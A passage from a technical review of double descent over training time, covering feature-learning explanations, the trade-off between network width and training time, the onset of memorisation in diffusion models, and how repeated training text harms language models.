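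The correlation vanishes in the second descent, which is the part that most needs explaining. The high correlations before it are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that each drift in one direction over 10 or 30 epochs will be correlated. The shares and the test error also changed direction at nearly the same epochs, which is stronger evidence.

The pattern also varies across settings. The signs of the correlations reverse at 60% label noise, and also at 20% noise with MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier. EfficientNetB0, another compact classifier, shows no correlation. For CIFAR-100, Iwase and colleagues give two incompatible sets of figures, one with strong correlations of the opposite sign to those on CIFAR-10 and one with almost none.

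Without label noise, the shares still swung up and down, but test error had no peak. This fits the linear model of Heckel and Yilmaz quite well, because noise in that model affects whether the test loss peaks but not how fast the model learns each feature.

Iwase and colleagues doubt that shape and texture directly cause the peak. If they did, one share should peak before the other, but instead one rose as the other fell. Their measure partly guarantees this pattern, because the shares for shape, texture and neither add up to one, so a rise in one must lower the total of the other two. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence against two separate features, and the correlations that support them are weak evidence too.

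Iwase and colleagues found that a pre-trained network reached its first minimum sooner than one with the same architecture and data that started from random weights. They attribute this to a faster fall in training error. Effective model complexity would predict the same result, since a pre-trained network can fit more examples after a given number of steps. The explanation based on fast and slow features would also predict it, if pre-training helps the network learn the fast patterns sooner. Changing only the starting weights can therefore make overfitting start earlier.

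### Learning and forgetting at the same time

A network can get better at some images while it gets worse at others, and *Forget Me Not* measures both. The change in test accuracy between an earlier epoch and the end of training equals the share of test images that went from incorrectly to correctly classified, minus the share that went from correctly to incorrectly classified. If accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, the network may have corrected its answers on 5% of the images and become wrong on another 3%.

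Such losses also occurred without added label noise, even as overall accuracy kept rising. Among ConvNeXt image classifiers trained on ImageNet, larger networks lost more images than smaller ones with similar accuracy. Losses were also greater with smaller training sets. These losses may therefore be common during training, with test error peaking when they temporarily exceed gains. This explanation is close to the fast-and-slow-features account.

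That account also better explains the second descent, because most of the images networks learn late in training are correctly labelled. The best evidence for effective model complexity is that the test loss of Kubo's largest network peaked when the network had nearly fitted the training set. Both accounts are compatible with networks learning correct labels first and with a peak requiring label noise. Apart from the experiments that changed label noise, starting weights or last layers, all this evidence is correlations within a training run, where almost everything changes together.

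A more direct test would be to remove the correctly labelled training images that the network has not yet fitted at the first peak, then continue training. If the second descent comes from learning slow features, removing these images should shrink it considerably more than removing the same number of correctly labelled images at random. If it comes from the network settling on a smoother fit, the choice of images should make little difference.

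## Trading model size against training time

Few of the experiments so far recorded when networks of different sizes reached their peaks. Boopathy and Fiete (2024), in *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence*, argue that making a network larger by some factor acts like training it longer by the same factor. If so, a network twice the size would go through the same test curve twice as fast and reach its first peak in half as many epochs. But their experiments timed a point much earlier than the peak, and the rule depends on how the network is set up.

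### Why more parameters speed up learning

The proof concerns a simplified model. A large network has P parameters, collected in a vector β, but its function depends on only r combinations of them, α = Kβ, where K is a fixed matrix. A smaller network is a version of the large one that can move only in p random directions:

$$\beta=\beta_0+R\theta$$

The p entries of θ are the parameters it trains, and the entries of R are independent standard Gaussian numbers. If L is the loss and η the learning rate, gradient descent with very small steps gives

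$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=-\eta\,K R R^\top K^\top\nabla L(\alpha)\approx-\eta\,p\,K K^\top\nabla L(\alpha)$$

The approximation works because RRᵀ is a sum of p random matrices, each equal to the identity on average. In the final expression, p appears only as a multiplier of η, so adding parameters acts like raising the learning rate. After time t, the function depends on p and t only through the product pt.

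To see why, suppose a prediction is the sum of p adjustable numbers. A gradient step changes each number by the same small amount, so the prediction changes by p times that amount. Doubling p therefore doubles the change per step.

The theorem limits how far the network can stray from this idealised path. With probability at least 1 − ε, the distance is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{p\,\varepsilon}}\,\big(e^{c\,pt}-1\big)$$

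where C and c don't depend on p or t. For a fixed amount of progress pt, the bound tightens as the network grows. In a small network, the random directions may happen to line up badly with the ones that matter. The bound also loosens exponentially as training goes on, because a small early deviation could grow into a large one. Between c·pt = 1 and c·pt = 10, the bracket grows from 1.7 to about 22,000, and p would have to be some 160 million times larger to keep the same guarantee. This is a worst case, and real deviations may be far smaller, but it offers little assurance about anything as late as a first peak.

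The model also requires p to be larger than r. Every network in the comparison can then represent the same functions, and the smaller ones only learn more slowly. In the ResNet experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, the narrowest networks never came close to fitting the training set. Under the theorem, the only possible explanation is that they weren't trained for long enough.

### The same widening can speed up or slow down training

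The speed-up depends on the parameterisation, which is the way that initial weights, outputs and learning rates scale with width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) works through one step of gradient descent in the standard parameterisation. The output is a weighted sum over n hidden units, each with an activation x of roughly constant size. A step changes each output weight in proportion to its unit's activation, so the prediction moves by an amount proportional to

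$$\eta\,(x_1^2+\dots+x_n^2)\approx\eta\,n$$

Doubling the width therefore doubles the movement. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (2020) describes the same problem using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far an update on one example moves the prediction on another. In the standard parameterisation, this kernel grows without limit as the network widens.

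At a fixed learning rate, a sufficiently wide network will overshoot. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that the largest stable rate falls as 1/width under squared-error loss, but only as 1/√width in deep networks trained with SGD under the usual classification loss. Researchers who retune the learning rate for every width may therefore cancel some or all of the speed-up from width, and with it any shift in the peak that comes from speed alone.

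Other parameterisations remove the effect. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterisation divides each layer's signals by the square root of its input width. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) notes that the largest stable learning rate then doesn't depend on width. In the random-subspace model, the equivalent would be dividing R by √p. RRᵀ would then be close to the identity whatever the size of the network, and p would no longer appear in the equation. Boopathy and Fiete acknowledge that their result assumes a standard parameterisation and that the trade-off may take another form under NTK.

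In maximal-update parameterisation, each layer's features change at a rate that doesn't depend on width. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compared this parameterisation with NTK in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Wider networks trained slightly faster under maximal-update parameterisation but more slowly under NTK. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports loss curves that converge as width grows under maximal-update parameterisation, including for a convolutional network trained with squared-error loss, which Boopathy and Fiete also used.

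Overfitting can start later in larger networks. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) analysed networks whose output is an average over m hidden units. When the output weights start small, substantial overfitting begins only after a time that grows in proportion to m. In their main analysis, the number of examples also grows with m, so the delay is not due to width alone. Their test error has no second descent, so the result describes only when overfitting starts.

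### What the experiments timed

Boopathy and Fiete first checked the rule on a linear model with 1,000 parameters, in which training could adjust only p random combinations of them. The number of steps needed to reach a given loss fell in proportion to p, as predicted.

They then trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a six-layer multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Each network came in seven widths, the widest 100 times the narrowest. The main runs used SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 32 and squared-error loss, and lasted 100 epochs. Training sets ranged from 100 to 50,000 examples, but each comparison between widths held the number of examples fixed, so a network that needed fewer epochs also needed fewer steps.

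The experiment measured how many epochs a network needed to reach "non-zero generalization", defined as a test loss below 0.09. If the labels are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, a model that gives every class a score of 0.1 has a loss of (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/10, which is exactly 0.09. A network therefore reached the threshold when it first did better than a constant guess. This happens during the first descent in test loss, probably long before any peak.

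In every combination of network and dataset, larger networks reached this point in fewer epochs, roughly in the predicted proportion. "Size" here means the cube root of the parameter count, so eight times as many parameters should halve the number of epochs. On MNIST, the narrowest perceptron has about 8,400 parameters and the widest about 4.8 million, which is about 570 times as many parameters but only about eight times the size.

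The cube root comes from a rough argument about how many examples a network can fit. A network with layers of width m has about m² parameters but must encode about m numbers for each of n examples, so its training error should depend on the ratio n/m. If the network behaves like an average of m² small independent models, the error should be about n²/m². The formula with this shape that also behaves like a linear model at its interpolation threshold is n²/p³. Setting the two expressions equal gives p = m^(2/3), the cube root of m².

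In the theorem, p controls the speed of learning, which none of this concerns. If p is the raw parameter count, doubling the width should make learning four times as fast. The one-step argument about the output layer gives a factor of two, and the cube root gives about 1.6. The experiments are decent evidence of a regular trade-off between width and early training time, but weaker evidence for this theorem.

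Boopathy and Fiete also used the rule to predict parts of the test curve. A network trained for 10 epochs should perform like one half its size trained for 20. On MNIST, small networks trained for up to 100 epochs predicted the performance of larger ones after a few epochs quite well, especially the size at which they began to generalise. This tests the rule on more than a single threshold, but it does not show when test loss peaks.

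### The exception under Adam

With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, the number of epochs needed fell and then rose as networks grew. Boopathy and Fiete suggest that Adam's adaptive steps become too small in very large networks.

Results from Haas and colleagues suggest the opposite explanation, that a fixed rate of 0.001 may have been too high for the widest networks. Adam roughly normalises the gradient, so each weight moves by a similar amount in a narrow network and a wide one. A wide network has more weights moving together, so its output changes more. In deep perceptrons, the best Adam learning rate fell at least as fast as 1/width. Lowering the rate for the widest networks would distinguish the two explanations, because it should help if their steps were too large and slow them further if their steps were too small.

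The exception matters because the best evidence that wider networks peak earlier comes from ResNets trained with Adam, in Nakkiran and colleagues' grid of model size against epochs. The ResNets' learning rate was ten times lower, so they may have stayed on the falling part of the curve, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Double descent over time, size and data

Boopathy and Fiete combine the rule with a linear regression much like those of Heckel and Yilmaz and of Stephenson and Lee. They replace t with pt in its test-loss formula:

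$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i S_i\,e^{-\eta\sigma_i^2pt}\Big)^2\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i N_i\,\frac{1-e^{-\eta\sigma_i^2pt}}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here σᵢ measures how much the training inputs vary in direction i, Sᵢ is the strength of the real pattern in that direction, and Nᵢ is the strength of the noise. As in Stephenson and Lee's model, noise concentrated in the fast directions, where σᵢ is large, can make the loss rise and then fall again as pt grows.

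This accounts for a peak over model size as well as over time. After a fixed number of epochs, a medium-sized network has fitted the noise but hasn't yet learned the slow patterns, while a large one has learned both. This peak doesn't require the number of parameters to match the number of examples. They keep the usual explanation for peaks over the amount of data, which is that directions with a very small σᵢ amplify the noise near the interpolation threshold.

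The conventional account of model size predicts that larger models need more data before test error falls sharply, because the fall comes once there are more examples than the model can fit. If size instead acts like training time, larger models should need less data. Among convolutional networks trained on MNIST with SGD, larger ones needed less data to generalise and to fit the training set. Training error also fell as the training set grew, although more examples should normally be harder to fit.

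The number of updates could explain much of this. Over 100 epochs, a network trained on 100 examples took about 400 steps, while one trained on 50,000 examples took more than 156,000. Networks with little data may have failed to fit it because they had hardly trained. Boopathy and Fiete rightly point out that conventional theory assumes training has converged and that practical training budgets are limited, but this means the experiment did not test the theory where it applies. A better test would use the same number of steps for every training set, or train each network until its loss stops falling.

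They also found that the damage from 20% label noise persisted as networks grew or trained for longer, but was more localised across dataset sizes. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, test error fell and then rose with model size, so the largest networks did worse than medium-sized ones. Both results are compatible with their formula. But these runs used Adam, and the trade-off had already failed in large networks trained with it, so a badly chosen learning rate could have contributed to the rise in error.

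### Would the peak come earlier?

If the rule held throughout training, a larger network's test loss would reach its first minimum, reach its first peak and return to that minimum's loss earlier, all by the same factor, and the peak would keep its height. On a logarithmic time axis, the larger network's curve would be the smaller one's shifted left. In the two-feature regression with v = 2, doubling the learning rate has almost exactly this effect, moving the first minimum from step 16 to about step 8 and the peak from step 76 to about step 37.

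The effective model complexity hypothesis also predicts an earlier peak in larger networks, so the direction of the shift cannot distinguish the two explanations. The common factor and the unchanged height are stricter predictions, but the existing evidence for them is not encouraging. Kubo and colleagues' largest fully connected network, with 14.4 million parameters, peaked at about epoch 7,000. Their 3.7-million-parameter network should then have peaked at about epoch 27,000 if peak time scales inversely with parameter count, or at about epoch 11,000 if it scales inversely with the cube root. That network had no second descent in a million epochs. The networks differed in depth and were trained with Adam, so the theorem does not cover them, but the discrepancy is large. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) found that in image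 generators, also trained with Adam, width changed the second descent far more than the initial fall and rise.

More training may not always make up for a lower learning rate, either. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) describes a network with 5,000 hidden units that learned good features from MNIST in 4,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. If only the product of learning rate and time mattered, 40,000 epochs at 0.001 should work as well. The experiments ran for up to 100,000 epochs at the lower rate, and the paper concludes that this rate may need an extremely long time.

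Research on how loss falls with scale raises a similar difficulty. If performance depended only on pt, it would improve at the same power-law rate with size as with time. The two rates differ in the solvable model from *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024). *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that language-model loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time but in inverse proportion to width. Size and time might still trade off at a fixed rate over part of training, but these results make a single rate for the whole curve unlikely.

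Testing this prediction would require training networks of several widths with SGD in the standard parameterisation, using the same noisy labels, batch size and learning rate. The runs would have to be long enough for the narrow networks to recover, with frequent measurements of test loss around the peak. The results to compare across widths are the step and test loss at the first minimum and at the first peak, the step at which the loss returns to its first minimum, and the training error at the peak. If increasing width only speeds up training, it should reduce all three step counts by the same factor and leave the training error and the loss at the minimum and peak unchanged.

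A second set of runs should use maximal-update parameterisation, which largely removes the effect of width on training speed. If test loss still peaked earlier in wider networks, the cause would have to be something other than a higher effective learning rate, such as a greater capacity to fit the training set. Vyas and colleagues came close to this experiment by training networks of several widths on 50,000 CIFAR-like images with half the labels noisy. They saw double descent during training and large differences between widths, but did not compare when the peaks occurred.

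## Diffusion models trained on faces

Experiments on diffusion models, which generate images, have measured how the timing of overfitting changes when only the amount of data changes. None of the classifier experiments so far showed this. The test loss of diffusion models starts to rise after a delay proportional to the number of training images. A later study of similar networks found a full double descent over training time and compared it across network widths.

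### How a diffusion model can copy its training set

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, an image x is mixed with random noise ξ:

$$x_t=e^{-t}x+\sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\;\xi$$

The number t sets how much noise is mixed into the image. The network receives the mixture and predicts the noise, ξ. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true noise. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

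A network that minimised the training loss perfectly would generate nothing new. Suppose each image is a single number and the training set consists of 0 and 1. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns one of them into 0.3, the original was almost certainly 0, so 0 is the best estimate for this training set. But if real images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best estimate is 0.3. A network that has learned to answer 0 pulls every slightly noisy image towards the nearest training image, so it eventually generates a copy. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with classifiers, which can fit every training label and still predict well.

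### Good samples first, copies later

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when in training diffusion models start to produce good samples and when they start to copy training images. They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it, on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. The training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 faces, and the networks had base widths of 16, 32 and 64, or about 1, 4 and 16 million parameters.

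All the networks were trained using SGD with momentum, a learning rate of 0.01 and no data augmentation. The batch size was 512, or the whole training set if that was smaller. Each face was given new random noise every time it appeared in a batch. Runs lasted at least 2 million steps, and the longest took 11 million.

Bonnaire and colleagues measured sample quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better samples. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They also tracked test loss on 2,048 held-out faces at t = 0.01, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.14.

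At width 32, sample quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training faces, n. Copies of training faces began to appear at around step 300n, which is about step 307,000 for 1,024 faces. In the 1,024-face run, none of the generated faces were copies at step 190,000, but 47% were by step 1,620,000.

The test loss reached its first minimum and began to rise somewhat before the first copies appeared. Both the rise and the copies began after a number of steps proportional to n. With 32,768 faces, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps. Bonnaire and colleagues report no second descent in test loss, so their result does not show when a first peak would occur.

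Wider networks produced good samples sooner and also began copying training faces sooner. For a network of width W trained on n faces, good samples appeared at about step 3,000,000/W, and copying began after a time proportional to n/W. Because both times shrink in proportion to width, the training set size at which they coincide hardly depends on width. Based on the results for width 32, that size is about 330 faces. With fewer faces, a network starts copying before its samples become good.

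This would be expected if extra width acts like a higher learning rate. The size of the effect fits the one-step argument, in which doubling the width doubles the speed, better than it fits Boopathy and Fiete's cube-root rule. From width 16 to width 64, the number of parameters grows 16-fold and both times shrink fourfold. Under the cube-root rule, they would shrink by a factor of only about 2.5.

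### The same times in epochs

At a batch size of 512, an epoch on n faces takes n/512 steps. The table converts the approximate times for width 32.

| Training faces | Steps per epoch | Good samples | First copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2 | step 100,000 (epoch 50,000) | step 307,000 (epoch 153,600) |
| 4,096 | 8 | step 100,000 (epoch 12,500) | step 1.2 million (epoch 153,600) |
| 16,384 | 32 | step 100,000 (epoch 3,125) | step 4.9 million (epoch 153,600) |

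With more training data, the model takes more steps to start producing copies, but good samples appear after the same number of steps. When the same results are plotted against epochs, good samples appear earlier and the first copies appear at the same point. Someone who saw only that plot could easily conclude that the amount of data does not affect when memorisation starts.

The conversion works the same way for any landmark on a test curve. If a landmark occurs at step s and the batch size is B, it occurs at epoch sB/n. So if s grows as some power a of the number of examples,

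$$s\propto n^{a}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{sB}{n}\propto B\,n^{a-1}$$

At a fixed batch size, a landmark comes later in epochs only if its step number grows faster than the training set, that is, if a is greater than 1. The value of a is 0 for the good samples and 1 for the first copies, so neither comes later in epochs as the training set grows.

### Why repetition is not enough

One possible explanation for the constant number of epochs is that a network starts copying a face after being trained on it about 150,000 times. Full-batch training can test this because every step uses every face, so after s steps the network has trained on each face s times, regardless of the number of faces n. If only this count mattered, copying would start at the same step for every n.

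When Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets with full batches on 128 to 512 faces, the first copies still appeared after a number of steps proportional to n, the number of training faces. Each full-batch step is one epoch, so the number of epochs was also proportional to n. If the figure of 300 steps per face applies, a network with 128 training faces starts copying after about 38,000 views of each face, and one with 512 after about 154,000. These experiments cover only a fourfold range of n, but the group found the same proportionality in small fully connected networks trained with full batches on 256 to 4,096 artificial examples, using either SGD or Adam.

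A face's contribution to training depends on how often the network sees it and on its share of each update, which averages over the batch. In full-batch training on n faces, each face supplies 1/n of every update. With a smaller batch of size B, a face appears in only a fraction B/n of the steps but supplies 1/B of the update when it does, which again averages 1/n per step. After s steps, its total contribution is s/n whatever the batch size. The network can learn the peculiarities of one face only from that face, so learning them takes a number of steps proportional to n. It learns what faces have in common from all of them, so the time this takes does not depend on n.

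On this reasoning, the batch size should not affect the step at which memorisation begins. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, confirmed this for networks with one hidden layer, using batches that ranged from small to the full training set. They also found, independently, that memorisation is delayed in proportion to the training set size n in much larger models, including U-Nets with about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and diffusion models trained on 64 to 1,024 passages of text. They timed memorisation by the step at which the test loss began to differ from the training loss.

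Marion and Wu's results are harder to reconcile with this. They trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 with Adam and fresh noise, and the step at which memorisation began was again proportional to n, but also inversely proportional to the batch size, which they varied from 16 to 128. With a batch eight times as large, memorisation began after about an eighth as many steps, at about the same epoch, as the repetition account predicts. If this rule extended to full batches, memorisation would begin at the same step for every n, which contradicts the full-batch results.

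Adam may explain part of the difference. Small batches have noisier and therefore larger gradients, and because Adam normalises them, less of each step goes in a useful direction. But even if noise dominates the gradients, a batch eight times as large should speed up training only by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. The full-batch experiments are good evidence that repetition alone does not determine when memorisation happens, but batch size may matter in some training set-ups. Training one U-Net with both optimisers, at batch sizes from 16 up to the whole training set, would show which set-ups these are.

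### Two groups of eigenvalues

Bonnaire and colleagues derived the two timescales in a random-features model with p hidden units, trained by full-batch gradient descent on n random Gaussian vectors with d entries each. Training splits into independent directions, each with an eigenvalue λ that measures how much the hidden units vary along it on the noisy training data. Learning a direction takes time proportional to (p/d)/λ.

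When p is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the eigenvalues that affect the loss form two separate groups:

$$\lambda_{\text{large}}\sim\frac{p}{d}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{time}\sim 1,\qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{small}}\sim\frac{p}{n}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{time}\sim\frac{n}{d}$$

Learning the directions with large eigenvalues, which carry the general structure of the data, lowers both training and test loss. The directions with small eigenvalues carry details specific to the training set, so the test loss rises as the model learns them, even though the training loss falls. Adding data shrinks only the small eigenvalues, which delays overfitting without delaying learning the general structure.

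The delay is proportional to n only while p is far larger than n, because the smallest eigenvalue in the slow group contains the factor (1 − √(p/n))². The simulations used 6,400 hidden units (p) and training sets of 400 or more examples (n). Increasing n fourfold, from 400 to 1,600, reduces this factor from 9 to 1, so the estimated memorisation time can grow almost ninefold.

The model does not explain the effect of width. Neither time depends on the number of hidden units p, because the model divides its output by √p, which removes the speed-up from extra units.

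The delay also works differently from the one in Heckel and Yilmaz's regression, where doubling the data moved the first minimum from step 16 to step 27. In that regression, extra data only reduced the amount of noise to fit and did not change how fast the model learned each feature. In a diffusion model, extra data slows the overfitting itself, so doubling the data doubles the time before memorisation starts. This assumes the gradient is averaged over the training set. With the summed gradient that Bodin and Macris used, memorisation would start at the same time for every training set size n, and good samples would appear sooner with more data.

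Favero and colleagues reached a similar result for kernel methods. Directions concentrated around a single training image have eigenvalues proportional to 1/n, which puts a lower limit on how long memorisation takes.

*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the slow group may be peculiar to diffusion models, because it arises when the network sees each image with many different samples of noise. With only one sample per image, the problem becomes ordinary regression with noisy labels, and the group of eigenvalues linked to memorisation disappears. Classifiers trained with wrong labels therefore may not start to overfit after a time proportional to n. In U-Nets, a penalty aimed at the directions linked to memorisation suppressed it. This is better evidence for the eigenvalue explanation than the match in timing, because the penalty changes the supposed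 cause directly.

### A second descent with frozen noise

Urfin and the same three colleagues later found a full double descent over training time in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*. This time, they drew m samples of noise for each face before training and used only those. A network can memorise this fixed noise, much as a classifier can memorise wrong labels drawn once before training.

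The experiment on training time used 2,048 CelebA faces with eight noise samples each, or 16,384 pairs. Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets of many widths, up to 192 (240 million parameters), for 2 million steps using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 128. If an epoch is one pass through all the pairs, it takes 128 steps, and each run lasted about 15,600 epochs. The test loss was an average over all noise levels, not just t = 0.01.

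The test loss curves had the same three shapes that Nakkiran and colleagues found in classifiers. In the smallest networks, test loss fell throughout training. At widths 16 to 64, it fell and then rose. At width 96 and above, it fell to a minimum near step 10,000 (about epoch 78), rose to a peak and fell again.

At the end of training, test loss peaked roughly at the width where the number of parameters equalled the number of noise values to fit. There were about 17 million of these values (16,384 pairs times 1,024 pixels), which puts the threshold at a width of about 50. A network of width 64 has about 27 million parameters but had no second descent within the run, possibly because a network only slightly above the threshold needs most of the run to fit its data. The peak over width also moved towards narrower networks as training went on, so training time and width could partly substitute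 for each other, as in the ResNet experiments.

However, the curves for different widths nearly coincided for much of training, through the first fall and the rise after it. Only the second descent clearly differed, and it was sharper in wider networks. If wider networks leave the shared rising curve sooner, their first peak is earlier and lower. This is an inference from the shape of the curves, because the paper does not list the steps at which the peaks occurred.

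This comparison used a single training set, so it does not show how more faces would move the peak. A related experiment varied the number of noise samples per face, with 16,384 faces and a network of width 64. With more samples, the first minimum was lower and came at a later step, though the effect levelled off at about 16 samples per face.

### Two conflicting results on width

In the frozen-noise experiment, extra width hardly moved the first minimum, so it did not simply speed up all of training. This seems to conflict with the earlier U-Net study, in which doubling the width halved both the time to good samples and the time to the first copies.

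The two studies differ in several ways, so any explanation is conjecture. One possible explanation is that the earlier study compared widths by sample quality and copying, while the later one compared them by test loss. Copies appear some time after the test loss turns upward, so a wider network could produce its first copies sooner even if its test loss turns upward at the same step as a narrower one's.

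The optimiser also changed from SGD to Adam, and the noise from fresh to frozen. Adam alone is probably not why width stopped affecting the early part of the curve. Marion and Wu used Adam with fresh noise on networks of 3 million to 201 million parameters, and test loss diverged from training loss sooner in the larger ones. Frozen noise is a better candidate, but it is not obvious why it would have this effect. Training with SGD and frozen noise, and with Adam and fresh noise, and recording both test loss and copies in each run, would help to separate these explanations.

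Making a model wider may speed up memorisation without speeding up the production of good samples. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that a model of width 4,096 memorised over 95% of its training examples within 4,000 epochs, while one of width 256 had memorised barely 10% after 100,000. Yet the wider models were slightly slower to start producing valid samples. In the U-Nets trained by SGD, the time to good samples and the time to memorisation shrank together as width increased.

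### Why the loss stays above its first minimum

In the widest frozen-noise networks, the second descent did not bring the test loss back down to its first minimum, so stopping early was better. Wider networks reached a lower test loss at their best stopping points. Some wide classifiers, by contrast, ended below their first minimum.

To find out why, Urfin and colleagues also measured the loss on the training faces with fresh noise. A network that had only memorised the frozen noise would have a high loss here, but large networks reached a very low loss after long training. They had generalised to new noise, which is consistent with the usual account of double descent, in which training selects a smooth fit. But they had become good at restoring the training faces, which is the wrong skill for a new face. In the example with single numbers, such a network keeps getting better at outputting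 0 or 1, so it still outputs 0 when the right answer is 0.3.

As networks grew past the interpolation threshold, the variance of their predictions fell, as in ordinary regression, but the bias levelled off at a high value because even the average prediction leaned towards the training faces. These measurements compare fully trained networks of different sizes. The same plausibly happens over training time, but the group did not measure bias and variance during a run.

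The harm from overfitting depends on m, the number of noise samples per image. In the group's random-features model, m = 1 is ordinary regression, and the test loss of large models ends below its first minimum. Overfitting is more harmful at m = 2. As m grows, the peak over model size moves to larger models and finally disappears, leaving a single U-shaped curve. With fresh noise in each epoch, m equals the number of epochs, which had reached about 150,000 when the U-Nets in the earlier study began to copy. Such a large m may be why test loss has no second descent in this case.

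Sample quality can show a double descent even when test loss does not. Marion and Wu found this in a single run, where FID had a second descent whether they compared the generated images with the training set or the test set. They point out a similar bump in the FID curves of Bonnaire and colleagues, most visible with 1,024 faces. The cause is unknown. The network might learn to remove heavy and light noise at different speeds, but splitting the loss by noise level revealed no meaningful pattern. The bump did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

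## Language models trained on repeated text

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Most are trained on their text too few times to memorise it. When some of the text repeats often, test loss can rise and then fall again during a single run. But most published figures on this peak come from comparing the final losses of separate runs, not from tracking the loss within one run.

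### A small subset seen many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate the pattern clearly in language models, in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained transformers of up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Some of these tokens came from text used only once, and the rest came from a small random subset repeated many times. At 10% repetition, for example, the 10 billion repeated tokens could be 100 million tokens used 100 times or 10 million used 1,000 times. A repeat is a pass through this subset, not the whole training set. The test text included nothing from the subset.

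In several 800-million-parameter models trained with 90% repetition and between 100 and 10,000 repeats, test loss fell, rose midway through training, and fell again. With 50% repetition, the loss plateaued for a long time instead of rising. All these runs used the same model size and total number of tokens, but the size of the repeated subset varied. The paper's text doesn't report the training step at which any of the peaks occurred, so it doesn't show how far a larger subset delays them.

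The peak appeared even though no label noise had been added to the text. The unpredictable details of each passage probably have the same effect as wrong labels. Many words could follow a given sentence, and a model that has seen one passage hundreds of times can memorize which word did, but this does not help it predict new text.

The damage appeared when models began to memorise the repeated subset. With 10% repeated data and about 120 repeats, models followed the usual trend in loss with size up to about 100 million parameters. Larger models did worse than this trend, and only they fitted the subset closely. Hernandez and colleagues report that the peaks and plateaus during training also occurred as loss on the subset approached zero.

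"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" explains the damage with some rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model memorises a tenth of its training text perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on the rest, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly lower than before. The damage should be greatest when the repeated subset is of intermediate size, small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. When repeated text made up 10% of the training data and was repeated about 100 times, the 800-million-parameter model was nearly as bad as one with 340 million parameters.

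Memorisation harmed some abilities more than others. At the worst repeat count, with repeated text making up 3% of the training data, several models matched the test loss of models about 15% smaller, but copied a repeated paragraph only as well as models with a third of their parameters. The repetition also damaged induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

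### Within a run and across runs

After a model has processed τ tokens, it has seen a subset of D tokens r times, where

$$r=\frac{f\,\tau}{D}$$

and f is the share of training tokens that come from the subset. Along a single run, D is fixed and r grows because τ grows. Across finished runs of equal length, τ is fixed and r is higher only because the subset is smaller. A plot of test loss against r can therefore follow one model as it memorises one body of text, or compare models that have had different amounts of text to memorise.

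Final test loss can peak at an intermediate number of repeats even if test loss never rises during any run. In an invented example, test loss falls steadily in three runs. It ends at 2.00 with a large subset seen 10 times, 2.15 with a medium one seen 100 times, and 2.05 with a tiny one seen 1,000 times.

The two peaks may still be linked. A smaller repeated subset takes less time to memorise, so any bump in test loss should come earlier in the run. By the end of training, a model with a tiny subset has passed its bump, while a model with a large one has not reached it. The model that stops near the top of its bump then has the worst final loss. Hernandez and colleagues believe that epoch-wise double descent causes the damage. This is convincing at 90% repetition, where the bumps are visible, but less certain at 10%, because the paper shows training curves only for 50% and 90%.

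### The worst number of repeats

Their best-known result concerns finished runs. For each model size, they estimated the range of repeat counts that did at least half of the maximum damage. Both edges of this range followed a power law in the number of parameters, N:

$$r_{\text{lower}}=4.2\times10^{6}\,N^{-0.56},\qquad r_{\text{upper}}=5.1\times10^{7}\,N^{-0.50}$$

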